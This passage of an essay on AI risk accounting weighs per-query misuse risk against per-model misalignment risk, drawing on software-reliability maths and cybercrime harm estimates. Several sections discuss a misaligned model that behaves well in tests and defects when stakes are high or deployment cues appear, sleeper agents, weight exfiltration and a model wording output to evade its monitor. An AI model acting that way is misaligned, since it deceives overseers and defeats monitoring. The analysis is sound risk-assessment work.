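# Counting AI misuse risk by use and misalignment risk by model

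## The two risks and the idea of a risk budget

An artificial intelligence (AI) model can contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses the model to cause serious harm, for instance by asking it for help with a biological weapon. Misalignment risk is the risk that the model causes serious harm by pursuing aims that neither its developer nor its users intended. Developers and regulators have to decide how much risk to accept whenever they train, release or restrict a model. They could use a risk budget, which is a fixed upper limit on the total probability of catastrophe, or on total expected harm, from a set of decisions. Putting both risks into one budget is a problem because they do not seem to accumulate in the same way.

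Suppose a developer has trained one model and could release it either to a hundred vetted scientists or to the public. Misuse risk is much higher with the public release, because probably none of the scientists wants to hurt anyone, but a few among tens of millions of strangers might. The chance that training gave the model bad aims is the same for both releases, because training happened once, before anyone outside the company had access, and both groups would get the same model.

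Something close to this happened on 1 September 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic presented Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these are two configurations of one model with identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and vetted individuals and organisations can get direct access to it. The card gives the two configurations a single alignment risk rating of "low", up from the previous rating of "very low". Anthropic had split an earlier model the same way in June 2026, into Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

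In the real case, unlike the imagined one, the vetted group is smaller but also faces fewer barriers, so comparing the two configurations would not isolate the effect of user numbers. Anthropic attributes the new rating to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, so an estimate of a model's aims can evidently change after training even if the aims do not.

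### Misuse, misalignment and the conditions of release

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use bad intent to separate misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system is. They put other risks in two further categories: mistakes, where the system does not know that its output will do harm, and structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault. A budget for misuse and misalignment alone would leave out both.

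Shah and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. This is both misuse and misalignment, so a careless analyst would count it twice. They also use "knowing" that it acts against its developer's wishes broadly enough to include a system's learned, instinctive bias. For counting risk, it is enough to speak of a disposition, which is a stable tendency of a trained model to behave in a certain way, shared by all its copies. A model could behave well in every test and still have a disposition to behave badly in some situation that the tests never produced.

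The number of queries, or requests to a model, is only a rough measure of how much people use the model. An attempt at misuse may take one query or several thousand, and a single query can now set off hours of autonomous work.

A release condition determines who may use a model and how. The options range from internal use only, to access for vetted users, to a public interface, to weights that anyone can download. Safeguards are measures that make misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse, running classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, monitoring, and banning accounts. The release condition affects which safeguards are available, because once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer monitor what people do with them or block abusers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls for a separately calibrated safety margin for open-weight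 models.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, represent the release condition as a single number, the exposure multiplier (they call it the "exposure scalar"). They set misuse harm under public access to 1 and express the harm under any other condition as a multiple of that. The multiplier is below 1 for gated access and can be above 1 for downloadable weights, which people can copy, retrain and strip of their safety layers. They offer their values only as illustrations.

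Finally, affordances are the tools, permissions and access that a model has when it runs. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for the resources and opportunities in a system's environment, and uses "permissions" for what the system is authorised to do with them. Its distinction between these extrinsic factors and intrinsic ones, namely the model's capabilities and propensities, is the one that matters for a budget. A model with a disposition to copy itself to outside servers can do little about it in a chat window without tools. The same model, with the same disposition, is more dangerous when it has a company's passwords and an internet connection.

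### How a budget works

With a risk budget, every decision to train or release a model uses some of a shared allowance of risk. When none is left, the next release has to wait, or somebody has to reduce a risk already counted against the allowance.

The amounts can be probabilities of catastrophe or expected harm, which is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its size, summed over events. In expected harm, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths equals a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, because each amounts to one expected death. A budget in probabilities of catastrophe would treat these two risks very differently, and the result would depend largely on how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

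Why cap the total, when one could simply insist that each action be very safe? Suppose, purely for illustration, that each query has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a catastrophe through misuse. No reviewer would turn down a query on those grounds. A hundred vetted users who send a thousand queries each in a year produce 100,000 queries, and a total risk of about one in ten million. Now let ten million members of the public send a thousand queries each:

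$$10^{10}\ \text{queries} \times 10^{-12}\ \text{per query} = 10^{-2}$$

That is a one per cent chance of catastrophe in a year, even though each of the ten billion queries would have passed a test if assessed alone. Adding the risks slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, but the error hardly matters when the total is this small. A developer could set a stricter limit per query, but would have to tighten it again each time the number of users grew, which amounts to managing the total risk.

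### Risk thresholds and risk contracts

The risk budget's closest precursor in AI governance is the risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argued for it when developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, had begun to publish capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra safety measures become necessary. But a capability is only a proxy for harm, and the developers did not appear to have said how likely and how severe a harm they would accept. A risk threshold specifies this. For example, it might require that a model not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

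Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds but did not trust the risk estimates they require. Past incidents provide little data, researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail, and a company that must stay under a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. So they recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

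Their survey of other industries shows how much the choice of unit matters. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Flight-hours measure how much people use aircraft and plant-years measure how long plants have existed, which is roughly the difference between counting AI risk by use and counting it by model. Neither limit caps the total risk. A hypothetical fleet that flew 100 million hours a year exactly at the aviation limit should expect 0.1 such failures a year, and one that flew twice as much should expect 0.2.

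The rules for rocket launches come closer to a risk budget. US launches used to have three separate limits of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. To simplify licensing, the industry moved to one limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards combined. The total hardly changed, from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with very little toxic risk could now have more risk from debris. A common budget for misuse and misalignment would permit the same kind of trade. The launch hazards are easier to combine, though, because they all arise in the same launch and so can be counted in the same unit.

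Drawing down a total is an older idea in discussions of AI. *Risk Contracts*, an online forum post that seems to date from about 2016, proposed treating danger to humanity like carbon emissions, with permits that people could trade. Its subtitle calls it a crackpot idea, and the author wrote it in 35 minutes, according to its time stamps, but the rules are fairly definite. In the example, the holder starts with a budget of 5 × 10⁻¹², a five-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the world, and subtracts from it the probability that each action does so. Handing part of the budget to someone else uses up an extra amount, to cover the chance that the recipient breaks the rules. Whoever creates a new intelligent agent must give it a budget out of their own. These rules are meant to ensure that nobody builds an intelligent system without a budget and no system awards itself a new one, so the total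 is conserved however many systems there are.

The post applies this to AI systems that build their own successors. If each system passes on the same fraction of its risk budget, and each additional unit of safety work halves the risk that the successor goes wrong, then every generation needs a constant amount more safety work than the one before, and the total work grows with the square of the number of generations.

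Even a tiny starting budget for each person can add up to a large total risk. If each of seven billion people had a budget of five in a trillion, together they could run a 3.5 per cent risk of destroying the world. Replying to comments on *Risk Contracts*, its author suggested 10⁻¹⁵ for each person alive in 2016, which lowers the total to about seven in a million. Several readers doubted that anyone could measure such small probabilities, and the author answered that reliable upper bounds would be enough.

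### The split account and its two assumptions

A split account is a proposal to put both risks in one budget but count them differently. It deducts misuse risk for each query or attempt, and misalignment risk once for each trained model, however often people use it. Suppose the deduction is still the invented one in a trillion per query, plus an equally invented 0.5 per cent per model. The total deduction for a year of access for the hundred vetted users is then 0.50001 per cent, nearly all of it for misalignment. For a year of public access, it is 1.5 per cent, two thirds of it for misuse.

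Counting risk this way depends on two assumptions that need to be tested against evidence. The first is that misuse grows in proportion to use, so that twice as many queries bring twice the misuse risk. Anterola and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model, in which expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. But attempts are not the same as queries and may not grow in proportion to them. If the people most determined to do harm are among the first to sign up, the next ten million users add less risk than the first ten million did. If safeguards improve as a developer sees more abuse, the misuse risk per query falls over time.

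The other assumption is that misalignment risk is fixed at training. It is fairly plausible that a model's disposition dates from training, but it is a stronger claim that the risk does too, because a bad disposition needs an opportunity before it can do damage. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) scales the damage a misaligned model could do by the model's autonomy and by the share of downstream systems and users it can reach. It also sets a small minimum for reach above a certain capability, so that a powerful model in a sandbox does not automatically count as riskless. Shah and colleagues plan for monitoring and access control that would limit harm even if the model turns out to be misaligned, which would make little sense if training alone fixed the risk. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposed system for estimating AI risk continuously during operation, reject the idea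 that risk is an intrinsic property of a model. If they are right, a per-model charge would at least have to vary with the model's affordances.

The two risks may not be independent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A developer who uses such a technique to lower the misalignment risk counted for each model may therefore raise the misuse risk counted for each use.

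As of late 2026, no developer, regulator or standards body appears to operate a split account, although a company could keep one privately. The closest published idea is Banerjee and Raju's risk budget, which is also only a proposal and divides risk among datasets, hardware and models, not between misuse and misalignment. Some of what a split account would need is also missing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list criteria for acceptable risk as an unsolved problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's published framework gives minimal detail on how the developer determines the probability and severity of harm, both of which are needed to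 calculate a charge.

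## Theory: a risk that grows with use and a risk fixed at training

A split account counts misuse risk every time an AI model is used, but counts misalignment risk only once per AI model. Each method rests on a simple probability model, and working through both also shows when counting misalignment risk only once is wrong.

### The two curves

Let p be the chance that a single query leads to a catastrophe through misuse. Nearly all queries carry no such risk, so p averages over a huge number of homework questions and a handful of attempts at something terrible. If the queries are independent of one another, all n of them pass without a catastrophe with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

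$$1-(1-p)^n \approx np$$

and the approximation is good as long as np is small. When np is 1 per cent, for instance, the exact figure is 0.995 per cent. In this range, twice the queries bring twice the risk.

Misalignment involves an extra step, which happens before anyone sends a query. Training produces a misaligned model with probability m. An aligned model never causes this kind of catastrophe, by definition, while a misaligned one causes it with probability q on each query. The misalignment risk over n queries is

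$$m\left[1-(1-q)^n\right]$$

For small n, this is roughly mnq, which grows linearly with n, as misuse risk does. But once n is several times larger than 1/q, a misaligned model has almost certainly done its damage already, so the bracket is close to 1 and the risk levels off at m.

To get a total, one can simply add the two. The chance that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, whatever the connection between them, because adding can only count the overlap twice:

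$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le \left[1-(1-p)^n\right] + m\left[1-(1-q)^n\right] \le np + m$$

The expression on the far right holds even if the queries are not independent, as when one attacker sends a thousand connected queries in a single attempt. It also covers the case Shah and colleagues raised, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person. The sum counts that catastrophe as both misuse and misalignment, so it overestimates the risk, which is safer for a budget than underestimating it.

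However, the bound is only as good as the values of p and m used to calculate it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn about alignment techniques that make misuse easier, and such a technique changes both values.

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose p is 10⁻¹⁴, m is 0.1 per cent and q is 10⁻⁹, and people send the model a billion queries a day, or 3.65 × 10¹¹ a year. Then np is 0.00365, which gives a misuse risk of 0.364 per cent. A misaligned model would cause an expected 365 catastrophes a year, so the bracket is effectively 1 and the misalignment risk is 0.1 per cent. The total is about 0.46 per cent. With half as many queries, misuse risk falls to 0.182 per cent, misalignment risk stays at 0.1 per cent, and the total is about 0.28 per cent.

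The same invented inputs give these risks at other volumes:

| Queries | Time at a billion a day | Misuse risk | Misalignment risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 9 seconds | 0.0000001% | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
| 10⁹ | 1 day | 0.001% | 0.063% | 0.064% |
| 10¹⁰ | 10 days | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 10¹¹ | 100 days | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1.825 × 10¹¹ | half a year | 0.18% | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 3.65 × 10¹¹ | 1 year | 0.36% | 0.1% | 0.46% |

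The top row is a problem for the split account. It represents a year's use by the hundred vetted users in the earlier example. At that volume, the misalignment risk is a ten-thousandth of m and a hundred times the misuse risk, and it is still growing in proportion to use. A fixed misalignment risk of 0.1 per cent would be far too high for this group if the model had the same small chance of causing a catastrophe on every query.

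For a model with a billion queries a day, the flat charge is accurate from about the first week. It is also not very sensitive to q, which is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If q were ten times lower, the misalignment risk for the year would still be 0.1 per cent.

### Failure on demand and the probability of perfection

Software engineers worked out this pair of curves decades ago for programs that shut down reactors and control aircraft. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two camps that misunderstood each other. The statistical camp ran a program under realistic conditions and estimated its failure rate. The "perfectionist" camp inspected the code, tested it systematically and proved properties of it, hoping to become confident that it had no defects.

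Bertolino and Strigini put both camps into one equation. Write P_perf for the probability that the program is perfect and θ for the probability that a faulty program fails on any one run. The chance that the program survives T runs without failing is

$$P_{\text{surv}}(T) = P_{\text{perf}} + (1-P_{\text{perf}})(1-\theta)^T$$

Subtracting this from 1 and writing m for 1 − P_perf, q for θ and n for T gives the misalignment formula. The statistical camp generally assumes that P_perf is zero, which leaves (1−θ)ᵀ. Subtracting that from 1 gives the misuse formula.

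Which camp's number is more useful depends on how much people will use the program. In one of Bertolino and Strigini's examples, the protection system of a nuclear plant faces two demands a year for thirty years. If it fails on one demand in a thousand, it has a 94 per cent chance of handling all sixty correctly. A critical system in a popular car is used far more. A million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years make three billion trips. If the system fails on one trip in a billion, there is only a 5 per cent chance that no car ever has the failure. But someone who is 90 per cent sure that the system has no defect that could cause this failure can be at least 90 per cent sure that it will never fail this way, however many trips the cars make. A chatbot that receives a billion queries a day reaches three billion in three days.

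Engineers also have to decide which of the two quantities a piece of evidence is about. Bertolino and Strigini report, from admittedly limited experience, that the people who approve life-critical software think of an extra verification step as improving the odds that there is no dangerous defect, rather than as lowering a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly regard recommended development practice as evidence for perfection and not for any particular failure rate above zero. Likewise, care taken in training an AI model should mostly be evidence about m, and only weak evidence about how often the model would do harm if the training had gone wrong anyway.

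It may seem odd to give a probability to something that is already settled, since a finished program either has the defect or does not. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, suggests imagining all the programs that comparable engineering processes might have produced for the same problem. The probability of perfection is the chance that a program picked at random from this collection is perfect. Read this way, an m of 0.1 per cent means that one in a thousand comparable training runs would produce a misaligned model. It follows that a company which trains ten such models takes up to ten times the risk. Its misalignment risk does not grow much with queries, but it does grow with training runs. (I say "up to" only in the sense of the bound above: models from the same process may share the same flaw, and then they go wrong together.)

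The mathematics carries over completely, but most of the engineers' reasons for believing in perfection do not. Bertolino and Strigini find a claim of perfection plausible for a program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold in a few lines of code. They also find it plausible when the claim covers only certain kinds of failure, and either a formal proof rules those out or rigorous checks have covered a small, well-understood set of ways to do harm. A claim that a model is aligned covers only one kind of failure, which helps. But large language models are complex, nobody has a proof that one is aligned, and the ways one could do harm are many and poorly understood.

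Data are also scarce. To estimate P_perf, Bertolino and Strigini would want to know how many similar programs had turned out to be free of defects, but they complained that nobody was collecting such statistics. Thirteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody recorded how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The equivalent for m would be a count of comparable models that turned out to be misaligned, which is even harder to get because it would miss any model that successfully hides its aims.

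### Multiplying the two quantities

Once the probability of perfection is a separate number, it has a surprising use. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, which is too complex for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, asked what one can say about such a pair when channel A is merely reliable and channel B is possibly perfect. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand and p_B the probability that B is "not perfect". Their result is

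$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

The proof starts from the fact that the system can fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Under that assumption, the probability that the system fails is the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole, so knowing it doesn't change the probability that A fails on this particular demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

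Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two channels that are both merely reliable, so two rates of one in a thousand do not justify a claim of one in a million. Experiments have shown that even separately developed programs tend to fail on the same inputs, presumably because some inputs are hard for everybody. If channel A has failed, the input is probably a hard one, and channel B is more likely than usual to fail too.

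The result therefore depends on what "perfect" means. A perfect channel must never fail, and its perfection must not vary from one demand to the next. The uncertainty about it must also be aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance in the world and no further information would remove it, unlike epistemic uncertainty, which comes from our own ignorance. A valid proof of correctness would not be enough, because the proof may rest on a faulty specification.

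Nobody knows p_A or p_B, and beliefs about them can be connected even if the events are not. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust B less as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for faults common to both channels. With 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for A's failure and 10⁻² for B's imperfection, which they consider plausible and conservative, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that is C, so improving either channel would at most halve the bound.

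Misuse risk and misalignment risk have to be added, not multiplied, because either can cause a catastrophe alone. The reactor's risks are multiplied because both of its protection channels have to fail before there is an accident. The product also applies to a possibly misaligned model watched by a monitor, where the model is the possibly perfect channel and the monitor is the reliable one. A misalignment catastrophe on a given query requires the model to be misaligned and the monitor to miss what it does.

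If the monitor misses one dangerous action in a thousand (again an invented number), q in the worked example falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² and m stays the same. The misalignment risk for a year of heavy use drops from 0.1 to 0.031 per cent. Halving the number of queries now makes a difference, lowering the risk to 0.017 per cent. Better containment therefore makes it less accurate to treat misalignment risk as fixed at training, although 0.1 per cent is still a valid upper limit.

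I think the weak point in this use of the result is the assumption that B's imperfection gives no information about A. The worst-case assumption covers a misaligned model that misbehaves on exactly the queries where the monitor happens to fail, but not one that can make the monitor fail, for example by wording its output to avoid detection. The monitor's failure rate is then higher when the model is misaligned, so a rate measured on well-behaved models would be too low.

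### What a clean record can show

A developer who wants to know p or m can look at how the model has behaved so far. For a failure rate, a record without failures is informative but takes a long time to build. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the standard example: if a system handles 4,602 demands without failing, we can claim with 99 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands. This is because a system with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand would have only about a 1 per cent chance of completing that many demands without failing (0.999 to the power of 4,602).

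In general, 99 per cent confidence requires about 4.6/p clean demands. Showing that p is below 10⁻¹⁴, the value in the worked example, would take 4.6 × 10¹⁴ clean queries, or about 1,260 years at a billion queries a day. Aviation has the same difficulty. Rushby considers statistical testing feasible for failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴, and cites a calculation that testing for the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ could take 114,000 years.

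A clean year is also weak evidence about the year after. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, then after n clean queries, the chance that the next n will also be clean is only about 50 per cent. Justifying a higher figure requires other evidence, such as knowledge of who the users are and what the safeguards do.

Bishop and colleagues also assume that testers recognise every failure and that the test cases represent real use. The first assumption may not hold for misuse, because someone could get help from a model in March and carry out an attack in November, and the queries would look harmless until then. Faster computers do not remove this kind of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but that the trustworthiness of the test then limits what they can conclude.

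For m, a clean record initially looks much more powerful. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model is misaligned after n queries without a catastrophe is

$$m' = \frac{m(1-q)^n}{m(1-q)^n + (1-m)}$$

With the invented values of 0.1 per cent for m and 10⁻⁹ for q, one day of use, or a billion clean queries, lowers the probability that the model is misaligned to about 0.037 per cent. After three days it is 0.005 per cent, a twentieth of its original value. But one confirmed catastrophe caused by the model's own aims would raise it to 1, since an aligned model never causes one this way.

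The fast decline depends on knowing q. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) considers an assessor who does not know it. The assessor starts out 90 per cent sure that a system is perfect, gives a 5 per cent chance to a failure rate above one in a thousand, and has no view on how the other 5 per cent is spread over lower rates. In the worst case, all of that other 5 per cent falls on rates just above zero. Runs without a failure can then rule out failure rates above one in a thousand, but they cannot distinguish a perfect system from one that almost never fails, so confidence in perfection never rises above 94.7 per cent, however many runs there are.

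Zhao and colleagues thought this worst case too pessimistic for most reasonable assessors. When they required a smooth distribution with a single peak, 10,000 clean runs raised confidence from 90 to about 99.3 per cent. So the same record can be nearly worthless or very convincing, depending on what the assessor believed about tiny failure rates before the test.

In the worked example, suppose that half of the 0.1 per cent belongs to models with a q of 10⁻⁹ and half to models with a q of 10⁻¹³. After a clean year, the probability of misalignment is still about 0.048 per cent, almost all of it from models with the lower q, because they would probably have got through the year without a catastrophe anyway. If the next year is like the last, the chance that such a model exists and causes a catastrophe in that year is only about 0.002 per cent.

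In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) note that there are often good reasons to expect a program's successes and failures to be correlated, and that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who doubts independence can eventually lose confidence in a bound as clean runs accumulate, presumably because a very long unbroken run suggests correlation. This cannot happen if the assessor thinks the system might be perfect, because perfection would also explain the run.

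### A model that waits

All of this assumes that a misaligned model has some chance of revealing its misalignment on the queries it has already answered. A model might instead act only when the stakes are high, when it has the passwords to something important and a real chance of success. It would behave exactly like an aligned model on ordinary queries. The chance of a clean record is then 1 whether or not the model is misaligned, so by Bayes' theorem the probability of misalignment stays at m, which means that an initial estimate of 0.1 per cent would be unchanged after a billion clean queries.

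This resembles the stall that Zhao and colleagues found but is much more dangerous. A model with a tiny, constant failure rate will probably be just as harmless next year. But if a model is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, its clean record so far is no evidence that it will behave well when the opportunity comes.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) calls the missing condition stationarity, meaning that the model follows sufficiently similar policies in evaluation and deployment. Its examples of models that violate this condition include "sleeper agents", which behave harmfully only in response to particular cues. Researchers planted those cues deliberately, so sleeper agents are evidence that a model can have such a disposition, but not that ordinary training produces one.

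*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a toy grid in which an agent must get past lava. The agent behaves safely during evaluation, when guardrails are visible, but takes a shortcut through the lava when they are absent. More tests with guardrails would never have revealed this. The paper concludes that passing a set of tests is evidence about behaviour under the tested conditions, but cannot rule out different behaviour under other conditions.

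A model may also try to work out whether it is in a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) analyses an AI that cares only about what happens in deployment and occasionally finds a "smoking gun", a clue that could appear only in a test or only in deployment. In one case, the misaligned AI complies in every test and defects in deployment whenever it finds such a clue. If tests usually contain giveaways, an AI that sees none can also infer that it is probably not in a test.

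But a model that misbehaves only when the stakes are high can pass tests without detecting them. Testers avoid giving real power to a model they do not yet trust, so their queries are low-stakes.

The misalignment formula can still hold if n counts high-stakes opportunities instead of queries. Suppose a misaligned model would take each opportunity with a probability of 10 per cent, another invented figure. After 22 opportunities, the risk would reach 90 per cent of m, however many ordinary queries came before. If the model let all 22 pass, m would fall by a factor of ten. That would be excellent evidence against misalignment, but to collect it safely, a developer would have to stage fake opportunities that the model took to be real.

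### Disposition, credence and harm

People who say that misalignment risk is fixed at training may mean any of three things, and only one of them is roughly true.

The model's disposition stays roughly fixed however many queries it receives, though retraining can change it. Littlewood and Rushby hold that if testing reveals a failure in a supposedly perfect channel, engineers can no longer claim it is perfect and must replace the whole channel. Likewise, a developer who finds a misaligned model and trains the bad behaviour away has a new model to assess, and some worrying evidence about the process that produced the old one.

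The 0.1 per cent is an assessor's credence that the model has a bad disposition, and it should change with new evidence, as Anthropic's rating did in September 2026. Even a failure in another model from the same training process could raise m for both models.

The harm from a misaligned model is not fixed either. Besides opportunities and affordances, it depends on how quickly someone stops the model. This speed matters more than the levelling-off of the curve suggests, because the curve shows the chance of at least one catastrophe, not the expected number. In the worked example, a misaligned model that nobody withdrew would cause an expected 365 catastrophes in a year. Multiplied by the 0.1 per cent chance that the model is misaligned, that is 0.365 expected catastrophes, a hundred times the 0.00365 expected from misuse. If the developer withdrew the model after the first catastrophe, the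 expected number from misalignment would be 0.001, less than a third of that from misuse. A budget in expected harm would therefore need an estimate of how fast a developer can shut a model down.

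## Risk models: estimating misuse harm from attempts and access

Counting misuse risk by use requires a value for p, the misuse risk per query, and estimating it from a record of use without harm would take far too long. People who estimate misuse harm therefore tend to start from attacks instead of queries. They ask how many attacks there would be, how many would succeed, and how much damage the successful ones would do, with and without the AI model.

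### Counting attempts

For one kind of attack, say ransomware against large companies, the standard model multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{expected harm per year} = N \times P \times h$$

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. An analyst works this out for a world with the AI model and for a world without it, and counts only the difference:

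$$\Delta = N_{\text{AI}}\,P_{\text{AI}}\,h_{\text{AI}} - N_0\,P_0\,h_0$$

The AI model's misuse harm is the sum of these differences over all kinds of attack. Without the subtraction, the estimate would include harm from crimes that would have happened without the model.

When misuse risk is estimated from attempts instead of queries, more use does not necessarily mean more risk. Suppose that all of the misuse risk in the worked example, 0.365 per cent a year, comes from 73 serious attempts, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of success (both numbers are invented to fit). If use doubles because accountants start to check invoices with the model, there are still 73 attempts and the risk is still 0.365 per cent, so p has halved. A deduction calculated per use with a fixed p would have doubled even though the risk had not changed. But if another competent criminal group signs up, the risk rises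 while the number of queries hardly changes.

Misuse risk depends on how many people are both able and willing to do serious harm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a risk model for self-spreading malicious software, divides the risk into the attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. An AI model can give skills to people who already want to cause harm, but the number of such people is limited. This is one reason to expect misuse risk to grow more slowly than the number of users.

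What counts as an attempt is also a matter of definition. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) count an attempt only when a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in a particular way. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) consider criminals who steal and sell passwords, each of whom may run several phishing campaigns a year and send hundreds or thousands of emails in each. Counting campaigns gives a small number of attempts (N) and a fairly high probability that each succeeds (P), while counting emails gives a large N and a low P. The product should be the same, but assigning risk per attempt requires first deciding which of the two to count.

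A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post about this kind of modelling, doubted that multiplying the factors was very informative, because the number of attacks may shoot up if an attack becomes very profitable, and there may also be strongly diminishing returns. The commenter preferred to ask experts directly about the damage. The multiplication still holds for any given year, but it would be a mistake to change P and leave N unchanged.

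Murray and colleagues estimated how AI would change N in nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year. For ransomware against small firms, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change as AI got better at two sets of hacking tasks. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model playing five different experts. AI raised the estimated number of attacks in most scenarios, with the largest increases in amateur phishing and data breaches. But attempts per attacker were not the largest source of change in harm in any of the nine. The simulated experts' stated reasons were that more attacks bring a greater risk of getting caught and need infrastructure that many attackers lack. If that is right, one malicious user who sends twice as many queries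 is not equivalent to two malicious users.

This evidence is thin. In the one scenario where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts' estimates, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. Two of the three factors in the standard model, N and h, are quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

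### A calibration for Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues carry the calculation through to a total for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented in April 2026. They follow the six steps of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), as Murray and colleagues did, but use their own assumptions instead of expert surveys. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year. They divide this sum among ten kinds of attack, then assume that a public interface to the model would increase attempts by amounts ranging from 2 per cent for attacks on critical infrastructure to 20 per cent for phishing.

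For attacks on large companies, the estimated chance of success, P, comes from a test in which an AI model must complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 tries, so P is 60 per cent.

The table gives their figures for public access, with the extra attempts and the last column worked out from their inputs:

| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm a year | Expected harm per extra attempt |
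|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for account passwords | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2bn | $1,200 |
| Simple malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2bn | $2,400 |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15bn | $50,000 |
| Ransomware, small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25bn | $165,000 |
| Ransomware, large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4m | $12bn | $2.4m |
| Data theft, large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4m | $6bn | $2.4m |
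| Four kinds of attack by the most skilled groups | about 160 | 0.1–1% | $50m–$10bn | $0.25bn | about $1.5m |
| Total | 19.4 million | | | $67.9bn | |

An extra attack on a large firm does, on average, two thousand times as much harm as an extra phishing attempt. The 7,500 extra attacks on large firms account for 0.04 per cent of the extra attempts but 27 per cent of the added harm. So even a charge for each attempt would have to vary with who was attacking whom, which a developer can't tell from the number of queries.

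Most of the total also depends little on the ability the network test measures. The added harm would be about $55.9 billion with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that completed the same attack in 2 of 10 tries, and still about $49.9 billion with a model that never completed it. Nearly all of the $49.9 billion would come from phishing, simple malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms.

### The exposure multiplier and its parts

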